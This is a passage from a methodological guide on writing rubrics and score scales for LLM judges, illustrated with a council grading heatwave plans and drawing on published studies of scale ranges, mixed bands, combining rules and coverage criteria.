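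However, the five labels include "contradictory" and "irrelevant", so they don't form an ordered scale, and the model had to sort wrong answers by type as well as judge how good each answer was. Unweighted kappa also penalizes every error equally. The most common error was confusing "correct" with "partially correct", which a weighted kappa on an ordered scale would penalize much less.

Repeated runs give similar results. Deng and colleagues graded each answer ten times and kept only the grades on which enough runs agreed. At the strictest setting, which in practice required all ten runs to agree, they kept 85.6% of the answers when the scale had two labels but only 54% when it had five. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also took ten ratings of each response, on scales of 1–5 and 1–10. About one rating in five, and often more, differed from the judge's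 most frequent score for that response.

However, counting only exact matches penalizes long scales. A change from 7 to 8 on a ten-point scale is a smaller change of opinion than one from 3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but both count as one mismatch.

The best evidence for using more levels comes from research on search engines. *Beyond Yes and No* (2023) points out that many documents are only partly relevant to a query, and that models have difficulty sorting these into two classes. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares ranking search results by scoring each document separately with giving the model the whole list to sort. Using a large enough set of ordered labels for the separate scores narrowed the gap with list sorting, which is normally thought to work better. For many combinations of model and dataset, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Finer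 labels help with ranking because they break ties. Judging whether a document answers a query is much simpler than judging a plan, so the result may not fully apply to plans.

A judge may not use every level on its scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* notes that, on the same five-point scale, one model may use all five scores while another effectively uses only three. Scores often cluster near the top, so a judge can end up using only four levels of a ten-point scale.

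### Whether the numerals matter

The cleanest way to test whether the numerals themselves affect a judge's scores is to change only the numerals. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reversed the scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", and kept the descriptions the same. They then converted the reversed scores back, which on a five-point scale means subtracting each score from 6. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would give every text the same converted score as it gave on the original scale.

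Judges can also change their scores when they repeat the same task, so the experiment included a second run with the normal scale. On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, gave the same score in 98% of cases when it repeated the normal scale and in 81% when the scale was reversed. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and only 4 for GPT-5.4, a difference that the reversed-scale figures alone would not show. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations, and in 30 of them by more than 2 points.

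Some familiar scales use low numbers for good work. In German schools, for example, 1 is the best mark. A rubric writer who needs such marks can have the judge give high numbers to good work and then convert them with a program. Kim and colleagues suggest grading in both directions and averaging the results. They found that this did not harm agreement with humans, but it doubles the number of model calls.

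In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) also compared scales directly. They had ten reasoning models, most of them from 2026, rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity. Each model used four scales and three prompts of different lengths. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence from 1 to 7. The table shows the average distance between the models' scores, converted to the 1–7 scale, and the human averages.

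| Judge's scale | Error on sentiment | Error on toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| 0 to 1, with decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 |

The scales 1 to 7 and −3 to 3 both have seven levels, so any difference in ratings between them comes from the numerals. The ratings hardly differed for sentiment. For toxicity, judges using the centred scale rated sentences 0.31 points too high on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think this is because a zero in the middle suggests "neutral". A neutral midpoint fits sentiment, which can be positive or negative, but toxicity has no opposite, so a harmless sentence belongs at −3. Longer prompts that described the scores reduced the problem.

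The two finer scales gave smaller errors on both tasks, partly because they require less rounding. An average of ten human ratings can be 4.6, but a judge limited to whole numbers on the 1–7 scale can get no closer than 5. If the human averages are spread evenly, even a perfect judge would be off by about 0.25 on the 1–7 scale, but by less than 0.02 on the 0–100 scale. The finer scale helps someone who wants to predict an average human rating, but it helps much less if the score only decides whether a plan goes back to its writer.

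Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model is the largest source of variation. For sentiment, changing the model shifted a judge's average bias by 0.08 points, and changing the scale shifted it by 0.06. For toxicity, the scale had the larger effect, at 0.19 points against 0.15 for the model, but the effect of the scale fell to 0.07 without the centred scale.

### Odd ranges

A team with several of the same members as the reversal study tested a much wider set of numerals. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own answers to 2,284 tasks in mathematics, science, programming, chat and instruction-following. They used thirteen ranges, some ordinary and some strange, such as 0.74–1.48, and converted every score to a 0–100 scale:

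converted score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) × 100

On the other twelve ranges, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 scores by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Rounding to the nearest whole number on a 0–5 scale moves a score by at most 10 points, so rounding can't fully explain these differences. On a set of difficult chat requests, the average score also varied, from 97.4 with 0–5 to 93.3 with both 0–10 and 0–100, and 89.9 with 0.74–1.48.

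The worst results came from ranges with an odd upper limit. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues used 0–100 as the point of comparison:

| Range | Most frequent score | The same score converted to 0–100 | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 7.0 | 100 | 16.0% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 2.04 | 100 | 12.1% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 90 | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 80 | 81.5% |

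With a maximum of 7.2, the judge kept returning 7.0, a round number that looks like a top mark but converts to only 80. An unusual maximum did no particular harm when the judge used it, as it did with 2.04. For the 6.2–7.2 range, adding a sentence to the prompt that reserved the maximum for a perfect answer and the minimum for a completely wrong one cut the share of moved scores on mathematics problems from 64.8% to 3.2%. On the chat requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is harder to say when a chat answer is perfect.

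Kim and colleagues did not grade the same answers twice on the same range, so there is no baseline for the 14.2% figure. The reversal study did include such reruns, and GPT-5-mini changed its score in 17% to 27% of cases on the five-point tasks. On a 1–5 scale, every change is worth at least 25 points out of 100. Although the tasks were different, ordinary noise could plausibly produce much of the 14.2%, but not the 81.5% or a drop of 7.5 points in an average over 500 answers.

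The experiment also has no human scores, so it can show that scores from two ranges differ but not which range is right. The prompt gave the judge only the two ends of the range and didn't describe any score, so Kim and colleagues leave open whether judges with a full rubric are as sensitive to the choice of range.

The effect of the range also depends on the judge. When the range changed from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, scores moved by more than 10 points in 5.3% of cases for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. Rankings were much more stable than scores. When Kim and colleagues used six of the ranges to compare eight models on two benchmarks, the order of the models never changed. The choice of range therefore matters less to a council that only wants to know which plan is best than to one with a pass mark of 70, although the benchmark rankings used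 averages over hundreds of answers, which are steadier than scores for single plans.

### Which range agrees best with people

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared model scores with human scores on ordinary ranges. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score. This version of the correlation also falls when one group consistently gives lower scores than the other.

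| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 range did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The experiment didn't test whether judges cope better with fewer levels, because everyone could use fractions on every range. For example, they could give a 3.7 on 0–5, which is equivalent to a 74 on 0–100. If extra levels were the problem, 0–100 should also have done worst, but it came a close second.

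The low figure for 0–10 may be due more to the people than to the models. The students also changed ranges, so each column compares the models with a different set of human scores. The six men agreed with one another less on 0–10 (0.836) than on 0–5 (0.904) or 0–100 (0.898), while the six women were about equally consistent on all three. The models agreed with one another slightly more on 0–10 than on the other ranges. The figures in individual rows are also uncertain because each benchmark has only 25 items.

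The choice of model again mattered more than the choice of range. On the 0–5 range, GPT-4o reached 0.816, while Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, reached 0.596. Changing the range changed GPT-4o's result by at most 0.056.

### Why the studies favour different scales

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study measures success. Both Sharma and colleagues and Deng and colleagues count matching labels, which almost always favours fewer labels. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measure the distance to an average human rating, which favours finer scales because averages are fractions. Godfrey and colleagues measure ranking quality, which ties reduce. The study of thirteen ranges treats 0–5 as the reference and counts departures from it, so no other range could score better than 0–5.

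The tasks and models also differ. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used single sentences and reasoning models. Li and colleagues used a mixture of tasks and switched reasoning off. In their experiment, the same model gave fairly similar scores on all three ranges when it compared sentences, but much less similar scores when it graded chatbot answers, where the standard is vaguer. A heatwave plan is closer to the chatbot answers, but none of these experiments tested several scales on anything like it.

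### A default and a small pilot

For checklist items, "met" and "not met" are a good default. If many plans would deserve "partly met", the item probably contains two requirements and should be split.

Whole numbers from 0 to 5, with a description for every score, are a reasonable choice for feasibility and anything else that is a matter of degree. The evidence that 0–5 works better than 0–100 is thin, but it is more practical because an author can write distinct descriptions for six levels and not for 101. Higher numbers should mean better work, and the prompt should state what earns a 0 and a 5. If feasibility is worth 30 points in the final grade, a program should multiply the judge's score by 6, since there is no benefit in asking the judge for a number between 0 and 30.

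Someone ranking hundreds of texts will want finer scores. They can use a 0–100 range, or they can keep the six described levels and average the scores, either over several runs or weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each score. Averaging can produce a score like 3.7 even though the judge is asked only for whole numbers.

The council can check the default with about 50 plans, borrowed from other towns if necessary:

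1. Two people grade every plan once, on the 0–5 scale with its descriptions.
2. The judge grades every plan twice on 0–5 and twice on a rival range such as 0–100, with the same descriptions attached to the matching numbers.
3. A program converts all the scores to 0–100 and compares them.

If scores from the two ranges differ no more than scores from two runs on the same range, the numerals don't matter for this judge, and the council can keep 0–5. If they differ more, it should keep the range whose scores are closer to the two people's. Because these human scores stay fixed, the pilot avoids the main weakness of the experiment by Li and colleagues. The council should also count how often the judge gave each score from 0 to 5. If it never gave a 1 or a 2 to plans that people scored that way, the descriptions of those scores need rewriting or merging.

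The council can test whether "partly met" is worth including by having the judge grade the checklist in two separate prompts, once with two verdicts and once with three. It can then check which totals rank the plans closer to the human ranking. *ResearchRubrics* did not include this comparison.

The main test takes 200 calls. Sending a 6,000-token plan in each costs about $0.24 in total at GPT-5.6 Luna's input price, so nearly all of the expense is the human grading. With only fifty plans, the margin of error is about ±11 percentage points if the judge and the people choose the same level for 80% of them. The pilot would therefore detect a range as bad as 6.2–7.2, but not a gap as small as the one between 0–5 and 0–100 in the table above.

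## Writing score bands that mix coverage, feasibility and consistency

After choosing a range of scores, the council has to describe the work that earns each one. If it wants a single score from 0 to 10, an obvious approach is to put all three criteria into every description:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | Covers all ten required points; fits the town's money and staff; no contradictions |
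| 7–8 | Covers eight or nine points; needs small changes to fit the money and staff; one minor contradiction |
| 4–6 | Covers five to seven points; the town could not carry out some measures; several minor contradictions |
| 2–3 | Covers three or four points; the town could not carry out most measures; a serious contradiction |
| 0–1 | Covers two points or fewer; unworkable; contradictions throughout |

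Each row combines coverage, feasibility and consistency, and the town's draft fits none of them, so a judge could defend a 7, a 5 or a 2. The draft covers nine points, which belongs in the 7–8 row. Its visiting scheme needs about six times the available staff, which belongs in the 4–6 row or lower. It also sends people to two cooled buildings that the town doesn't have, a serious contradiction that belongs in the 2–3 row.

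### Most combinations have no band

A simpler scale makes it possible to count the gaps. Suppose each criterion has three levels:

| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Five points or fewer | Six to nine points | All ten points |
| Feasibility | The town could not carry out a central measure | The plan needs changes to fit the money and staff | The plan fits the money and staff |
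| Consistency | A contradiction affects instructions to staff or residents | Only minor contradictions | No contradictions |

A plan's profile is its three levels, in that order. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible profiles, and a ladder of three mixed bands describes only three of them: (2, 2, 2) at the top, (1, 1, 1) in the middle and (0, 0, 0) at the bottom, leaving 24 undescribed. The five-band table above describes only 5 of 125. Each extra criterion multiplies the number of profiles but adds no bands, so even more profiles go undescribed.

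Some of these gaps are harmless. Most graders would put a plan with the profile 2, 2, 1 in the top band or just below it. The difficult profiles, 12 of the 27, combine a 2 on one criterion with a 0 on another. Real plans won't be spread evenly over the profiles, so this count doesn't predict how often the problem will arise. It may be rare if careful writers tend to do well on every criterion and careless writers poorly.

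### How the combining rule can reverse a ranking

When a plan's scores on the criteria fall between bands, the grader needs a rule for combining them, and reasonable rules can rank the same plans differently. In this example, plan A is complete and consistent but depends on visits the town can't staff. Plan B is the town's draft. Plan C is mediocre on every criterion.

| Plan | Coverage | Feasibility | Consistency | Average | Weakest criterion |
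|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

Averaging the criterion scores ranks plan A first, but ranking plans by their weakest score puts plan C first. The average suits a council that intends to edit the winning plan, because replacing one bad measure may be quicker than improving everything. If the council has to use the plan as it stands when the next heatwave arrives, the weakest score is more suitable.

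Giving feasibility more weight doesn't necessarily change the result. If feasibility has weight f and the weights add up to 1, plan A's weighted average is 2 × (1 − f) and plan C's is 1, so plan A wins whenever f is below 0.5. A council that gives feasibility 40% of the weight, more than either of the other criteria, would still rank the impossible plan first.

The two rules choose the same band for only 9 of the 27 profiles. Averaging the criteria and rounding to the nearest level puts 19 profiles in the middle band, while the weakest-criterion rule puts 19 in the bottom band.

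### How judges resolve conflicts between criteria

If the bands don't include a rule for combining coverage, feasibility and consistency, the judge has to supply one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) call this "silent value completion" when the judge names a winner that the rubric doesn't support and doesn't state the extra assumption behind the choice.

They tested it without giving the judges any answers to read or interpret. Six open models, with reasoning switched off, received a list showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria. The prompt told them to apply Pareto dominance, the strict rule from the essay experiments, under which a winner can't be worse on any criterion. If the criteria conflicted, the models had to reply that the winner was undetermined. The prompt also banned weights, priorities and majority votes. All six models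 gave the correct reply for all 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and all 289 ties. But on the 1,345 conflicts, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

Many of those choices depended on the order of the answers. The effect was strongest in GLM-4-9B, which named a winner in 1,091 conflicts but picked the same answer in only 176 of them after the two answers swapped places. Across the models, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and all of them favoured the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned this kind of majority vote. A majority vote would choose plan A over plan C.

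Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the criterion scores and the rule were both explicit. Three reasoning models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements. They did much worse with real text. When the rubric left out the trade-off and GPT-6.1-sol had to read the answers itself, it did not state its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

An explicit rule didn't fully solve this either. Pan and colleagues also tested four reasoning judges on pairs of answers where four human raters agreed that the criteria conflicted. The judges were told to defer in such cases but still named winners, from 16 of 45 times for GPT-6.1-sol to 25 of 29 for one of the open models. A judge may have followed the rule and still named a winner if it scored one criterion differently from the human raters and so found no conflict.

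All these experiments compared pairs of answers, whereas a mixed band requires the judge to place a single text on a scale. The results make it likely that a judge will resolve conflicts by a rule nobody gave it, but they don't show what score it would give plan A.

### A mixed scale for plans

Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, provide a real example of mixed bands for plans. They evaluate AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools, by having six LLM judges each assess a different aspect of the agent's work. One of them grades the quality of the agent's plan from 0 to 3. In summary, its bands are:

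| Score | Steps | Feasibility | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All clear and necessary | The tools could carry out every step | Every step justified |
| 1 or 2 | Some unnecessary or unclear, or minor ones missing | The tools could carry out most steps | Some steps lack explicit justification |
| 0 | Critical steps missing or irrelevant | The tools could not carry out many steps | Major gaps or invented reasoning |

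The full descriptions also cover how well the agent revises its plan after a failure. Scores 1 and 2 share one description, which Jia and colleagues deliberately left loose to give the judge some flexibility. A plan that omits a critical step but is otherwise feasible and well justified matches the bottom band on one criterion and the top band on the other two.

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, graded records of agents' work five times with each of the six prompts. The test set had 59 records, a few of which lack scores on some measures. The table shows how stable the scores were and how well they matched human scores. Spread is the average standard deviation between runs, with scores converted to a scale of 0 to 1.

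| What the judge graded | Krippendorff's alpha between runs | Spread between runs | Same level as the human, with 1 and 2 merged | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution efficiency | 0.934 | 0.053 | 35.6% | 0.623 |
| Choice of tools | 0.907 | 0.059 | 86.8% | 0.895 |
| Use of tools | 0.878 | 0.071 | 72.5% | 0.706 |
| Adherence to the plan | 0.827 | 0.082 | 86.4% | 0.917 |
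| Logical consistency | 0.732 | 0.079 | 88.1% | 0.764 |
| Plan quality | 0.628 | 0.171 | 69.5% | 0.672 |

Plan quality was the least reliable measure. Alpha alone is weak evidence of this, because it falls when the texts differ little in quality, and only 14 of the 281 known errors in the test set concerned the plan. On a different set of records, the efficiency judge's alpha was only 0.618, although its scores varied even less between runs than they do here. The spread in scores between runs is stronger evidence, because for plan quality it was more than double that of any other measure and equal to about half a step on the 0–3 scale.

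Mixed bands may not be the cause. The other five prompts also combine several faults in each band, and most of them gave stable scores. Mixing may matter less in the efficiency bands because their faults, such as repeated steps and needless retries, are all forms of wasted work and tend to occur together, while a plan can easily be complete but infeasible. Plans may also be harder to judge. Jia and colleagues did not test an unmixed version of the plan-quality scale, so we can't tell from their figures whether mixing is the cause.

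They did improve its reliability by having a program repeatedly rewrite the prompt and keep the versions that scored best. Alpha rose to 0.814 and the spread fell to 0.078. The new version allows decimals and assigns narrow ranges to particular faults. For instance, a plan with one harmless but unnecessary step scores between 2.1 and 2.3. When in doubt between two ranges, the judge must choose the lower one. All these changes were made together, so it's impossible to say which helped.

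The search rewarded small differences between runs and penalised average scores that moved away from those of the original prompt. It didn't use human scores, and the resulting ranges are strange. A plan that can't achieve its goal scores between 0.7 and 0.9, one that lacks several critical steps between 0.4 and 0.6, and one with mostly infeasible steps between 0.1 and 0.3. A plan with mostly infeasible steps usually can't achieve its goal, so it fits both the highest and the lowest of these ranges. The program made the trade-offs more explicit, but nobody had decided that they were right.

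### What happens when joined criteria are split

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) tested joined criteria more directly. They used HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 physician-written criteria. About a third of the criteria introduce a list with "all of the following" or "at least one of the following". Dixit and Hosseini split each list into separate items, divided the points equally among them, and had the same model grade the same answers again.

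Suppose a criterion worth 8 points lists four details about home visits. The split changes the score as follows:

| Criterion | Details in the plan | Points before the split | Points after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four details required | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| At least one detail required | 1 | 8 | 2 |

Splitting should therefore raise scores on "all of" criteria and lower them on "at least one of" criteria, and the results matched. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both answered and graded, conversations that contained a split "all of" criterion gained 18.9 percentage points, and those with a split "at least one of" criterion lost 8.4. When GPT-5.4 graded the same answers, the loss was 15.9 points. The effects were smaller over the whole benchmark, a gain of 2.7 points and losses of 3.1 to 6.0, because many conversations contained no joined criteria.

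The pattern reverses for penalties. When a criterion penalizes "at least one of" four mistakes, a single mistake incurs the full penalty, so splitting the criterion reduces the penalty for that mistake. Splitting slightly raised most models' scores on MentalHealthBench, where 53% of the "at least one of" criteria are penalties, but lowered them on HealthBench Professional, where only 11% are. Scores on a third medical benchmark changed by less than one point.

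The six models on HealthBench Professional and the four on MentalHealthBench always ranked in the same order when the same judge graded all of them. As with number ranges, this stability applies to averages over many answers, not to pass marks or single plans.

Most of the effect could come from arithmetic. In the example above, the judge may read the plan the same way before and after the split, and the score still changes because the points follow a different rule. The opposite movements rule out the possibility that the judge simply became stricter or more lenient between the two rounds. The way it reads could still have changed, because a judge that is too strict with long "all of" lists and too generous with "at least one of" lists would produce the same pattern.

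A program can separate the two effects without further grading by applying the original rule to the judge's verdicts on the split items. For an "all of" criterion, it awards the 8 points only if every item is met. If this score equals the judge's original score, the judge read the text the same way both times, and partial credit explains the whole change. Any difference between the two scores comes from a change in how the judge read the text, apart from the noise that would appear if it graded the same criterion twice. Dixit and Hosseini did not report this comparison.

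They also point out that a score change doesn't mean the original rule was wrong, since a physician may have meant "at least one of" literally. Likewise, the heatwave plan's criterion should stay joined if any one of a phone call, a visit or a neighbour's check is enough for a resident living alone.

The top band of the heatwave rubric is also an "all of" criterion, because it requires full coverage, feasibility and consistency. But the medical lists mostly joined points of a similar kind, so the experiment doesn't show how a judge handles a list that mixes counting required points with checking a budget.

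### Repairs

The council can combine separate scores in several ways. The next table converts the three-level scores of plans A, B and C to a scale of 0 to 10.

| Combining rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three criteria | 6.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| Weakest criterion | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Gate: a plan with 0 for feasibility fails | Fail | Fail | 5.0 |
| Cap: a plan with 0 for feasibility gets at most 4 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

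**Separate scores and a stated rule.** The model scores each criterion separately, which is called analytic grading, and a program combines the scores. Every grade then follows the same rule, and if the council changes the weights, it can recalculate all the grades without calling the model again.

*Graph-Structured Rubrics* (Chen, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. A model turns the written rubric into a fixed sequence of operations before it sees any answers. An LLM judge then scores the criteria, and ordinary code applies the averages, caps and vetoes in order. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the system gave exactly the reference score more often than a standard single-prompt method on all four datasets, by 0.62, 0.99, 4.78 and 6.75 percentage points. It also beat a plain weighted average on all four. The smallest gain is about ten answers out of 1,600, and on that dataset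 the system's scores correlated less well with the reference scores (0.392 against 0.441). The results support moving the rule into code, though they don't isolate the effect of any single cap or veto.

The choice of weights may matter less than the choice between an average and a gate, which treats a single failure as decisive. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, kept the criteria and each judge's verdicts fixed and tried four ways of weighting and grouping them. With each of two judges, the better answer won in about 71% to 73% of pairs under all four methods. But all four were forms of averaging, which usually agree when one answer is better on most criteria, and none included a gate.

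A stated rule also can't fix criterion scores that the council disagrees with. Pan and colleagues applied Pareto dominance to people's criterion scores in a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. The winner contradicted a rater's overall preference in 0.6% of cases when they used that rater's own criterion scores, and in 28.8% when they applied the same rule to the average scores of other raters.

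A **gate** is a pass-or-fail criterion that overrides all the others if the plan fails it. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of chatbots for family caregivers, uses gates for serious faults. Its judges score several dimensions, but any automatic-fail condition overrides those scores.

A gate is appropriate when failing the criterion makes the rest of the plan worthless. However, a single mistaken verdict at a gate rejects a good plan. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of acceptable plans at each of three gates, and the errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of acceptable plans. Whether feasibility should be a gate therefore depends on how accurately the judge can assess it. A gate also hides differences between failed plans, and the council may want to know that plan A needs one new measure while plan B needs a rewrite.

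**A cap** limits the total without reducing it to zero. In the table, it is the only rule that ranks C first and still separates A from B.

*SGHA* (Gharat and Komiyama, 2026) uses caps to grade research problems that an AI system has drawn from published papers. Five LLM judges score ten criteria from 0 to 10. A vague problem statement limits the overall score to 6, a proposal without sources gets at most 4 for grounding, and one that combines many loosely related ideas gets at most 4 for scope. The caps are part of the prompt, so the judges have to apply them themselves. The overall score is also each judge's own assessment rather than a calculated average.

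Gharat and Komiyama did not compare scores with and without the caps, and some of the caps probably made little difference. For example, proposals that don't list their own ambiguities can score at most 6 for dealing with ambiguity, but the three rival systems, which never produce such a list, averaged only between 1.48 and 3.57. Gharat and Komiyama's own system always produces one. Caps tied to missing sections favour texts written in the expected format, so rubric designers should check them for this bias.

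The council can keep the mixed bands and add a tie-break line for uneven plans, such as "If the criteria point to different bands, use the lowest of those bands." This still needs only one call, but it depends on the judge to score each criterion correctly and then follow the rule, and the judge leaves no record of either step. Asking for the band on each criterion before the final score would provide that record. Jia and colleagues' program produced an instruction to choose the lower range when in doubt. That instruction is less useful here because it deals with uncertainty about a borderline plan, whereas a judge may be quite certain that plan A is complete but impossible.

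A rubric can also give each uneven profile its own band. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) uses the official eight-tier scale for Thai bar-exam essays. A wrong answer with good reasoning earns 2 to 4 points out of 10, while a correct answer with unusable reasoning earns 0 or 1, so the scale gives priority to reasoning. But the tiers overlap, and every score from 0 to 5 fits at least two of them. A 3 could mean a wrong answer with good reasoning or a correct answer with only somewhat acceptable reasoning. The study therefore reports each judge's tier as well as its score. This approach is manageable with eight tiers for two criteria, but would not be with 27 tiers.

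### The heatwave rubric, rewritten

The rewritten rubric uses the three separate calls suggested earlier. For coverage, the judge marks the ten required points as met or not met, and a program counts them. For feasibility and consistency, it uses these bands:

| Score | Feasibility | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Every measure fits the money and staff | No contradictions |
| 4 | The whole plan exceeds the money or staff by no more than 10% | One minor contradiction |
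| 3 | The town could not carry out one supporting measure | Two or more minor contradictions |
| 2 | The town could not carry out two or more supporting measures | One serious contradiction |
| 1 | The town could not carry out one central measure | Two serious contradictions |
| 0 | The town could not carry out two or more central measures | Three or more serious contradictions |

The central measures are public warnings, cooled rooms and checks on old people living alone. A contradiction is serious if it affects instructions to staff or residents. If several descriptions in a column fit, the judge gives the lowest of those scores. Two further instructions stop the criteria from overlapping:

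- When scoring feasibility, ignore missing points and judge only the measures in the plan.
- Count a wrong fact about the town under consistency, and a demand for too much money or staff under feasibility.

The program then calculates the total:

total = 0.4 × coverage + 0.8 × feasibility + 0.4 × consistency

Coverage and feasibility are each worth up to 4 points, and consistency up to 2. If feasibility is 0 or 1, the total is capped at 4.

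| Plan | Coverage (0–10) | Feasibility (0–5) | Consistency (0–5) | Total before the cap | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 5 | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| B, the town's draft | 9 | 1 | 2 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The cap again moves C ahead of A. It also creates a tie between A and B, which the council can break using their uncapped totals. The report to the writers should include all the scores.

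The weights and the cap are illustrations. The council can set its own by discussing pairs like A and C before grading starts. If most members would rather receive A and fix the visiting scheme, the council should drop the cap. If most prefer C, it needs the cap or a much larger weight for feasibility.

### When a mixed band is good enough

Mixed bands are acceptable when few plans score high on one criterion and low on another. To check this, two people can score about 50 plans on each criterion separately and count the uneven ones. If there are only two or three, the mixed bands can stay and a person can read those plans.

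Mixed bands can also work for a first sort into "promising" and "not promising", if the rubric includes a tie-break line and nobody uses the score to explain a plan's faults. Sometimes they are unavoidable because the rubric has to follow an existing human scale, as with the Thai exam. In the experiments described earlier, one overall score often matched human graders better than the sum of separate scores, so separate scores are not necessarily more accurate. A mixed band is a poor choice when there is a pass mark, when writers need feedback, or when one fault can make an otherwise good plan useless.

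Direct evidence on mixed bands is missing. Pan and colleagues studied pairs, Dixit and Hosseini split lists of similar points, and Jia and colleagues measured a mixed scale without comparing it to an unmixed one. None of them had the same judge score the same texts with both mixed and separate bands while keeping the criteria and levels constant.

The council could run a small version of that experiment by editing one plan into 27 versions, one for each profile, and having the judge grade each version ten times with three mixed bands and ten times with separate scores. If mixed bands make scores less stable, the grades for the 12 profiles that combine a 2 with a 0 should vary more between runs than the grades for the three profiles that match a band, and separate scores should reduce the difference. The results would also show how the judge combines the criteria. A judge that averages them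 would put most of the 27 versions in the middle band, while one that goes by the weakest criterion would put most of them in the bottom band.

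## Writing coverage criteria

The rewritten heatwave rubric counts how many of the council's ten required points a plan contains. This gives a review in October the same weight as checks on old people living alone. It also leaves the judge to decide how much a plan must say about a point for it to count.

### From "covers the main points" to a list

A criterion such as "covers the main points" gives a judge very little to check. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had several small models pick the better of two answers to medical questions, using criteria at different levels of detail. Broad criteria such as completeness produced many ties, because the judges marked them as met in both good and bad answers. The judges chose most accurately when they used criteria that physicians had written for each question. However, the test favoured specific criteria, because a model had written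 each bad answer to satisfy criteria from unrelated questions.

*ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn a vague demand into a list of specific items. The benchmark tests AI research systems on 65 open questions about AI. For each question, a model extracted key insights from discussion records, papers and expert opinions, and experts corrected and extended the result. Annotators with AI training then turned the insights into yes-or-no items for a judge and weighted each from 1 to 3 by importance. One researcher drafted each list, a second reviewed it, and they tried the lists on sample reports. The finished lists have 931 items, about 14 per question.

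*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) sets stricter rules for rubric items. It tests models on mission analysis, the first step of military planning, in which a staff reads a packet of documents and defines the problem. Each of the 1,257 items must make one claim, have a yes/no answer, cite its basis, avoid overlap with other items, and be checkable from the model's brief alone. Because each item makes only one claim, an instruction to "protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" becomes two items. The rules also ban any item that a writer could satisfy by copying obvious text from the packet.

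### The formula and a worked score

Xu and colleagues calculate coverage as the share of the total weight that a text earns:

coverage = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here w is an item's weight, and c is 1 if the judge finds the item in the text and 0 if not. The council might weight its ten points like this:

| Weight | Required points | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public warnings; cooled public rooms; checks on old people living alone | 9 |
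| 2 | Trigger temperature; official in charge; transport to the cooled rooms; arrangements with care homes and the hospital | 8 |
| 1 | Drinking water in public places; rules for schools and outdoor work; review afterwards | 3 |

Suppose a new plan leaves out the transport and the checks on old people. It meets two of the weight-3 points, three of the weight-2 points and all three weight-1 points, so it scores (6 + 6 + 3) / 20 = 0.75. Without weights it would score 0.80.

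Weights can matter a lot for a single plan but seem to matter little for ranking systems. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues weight their required items 9, 5 or 2 and rank twenty models by their average scores over ten scenarios. The ranking is almost the same without weights (a rank correlation of 0.99).

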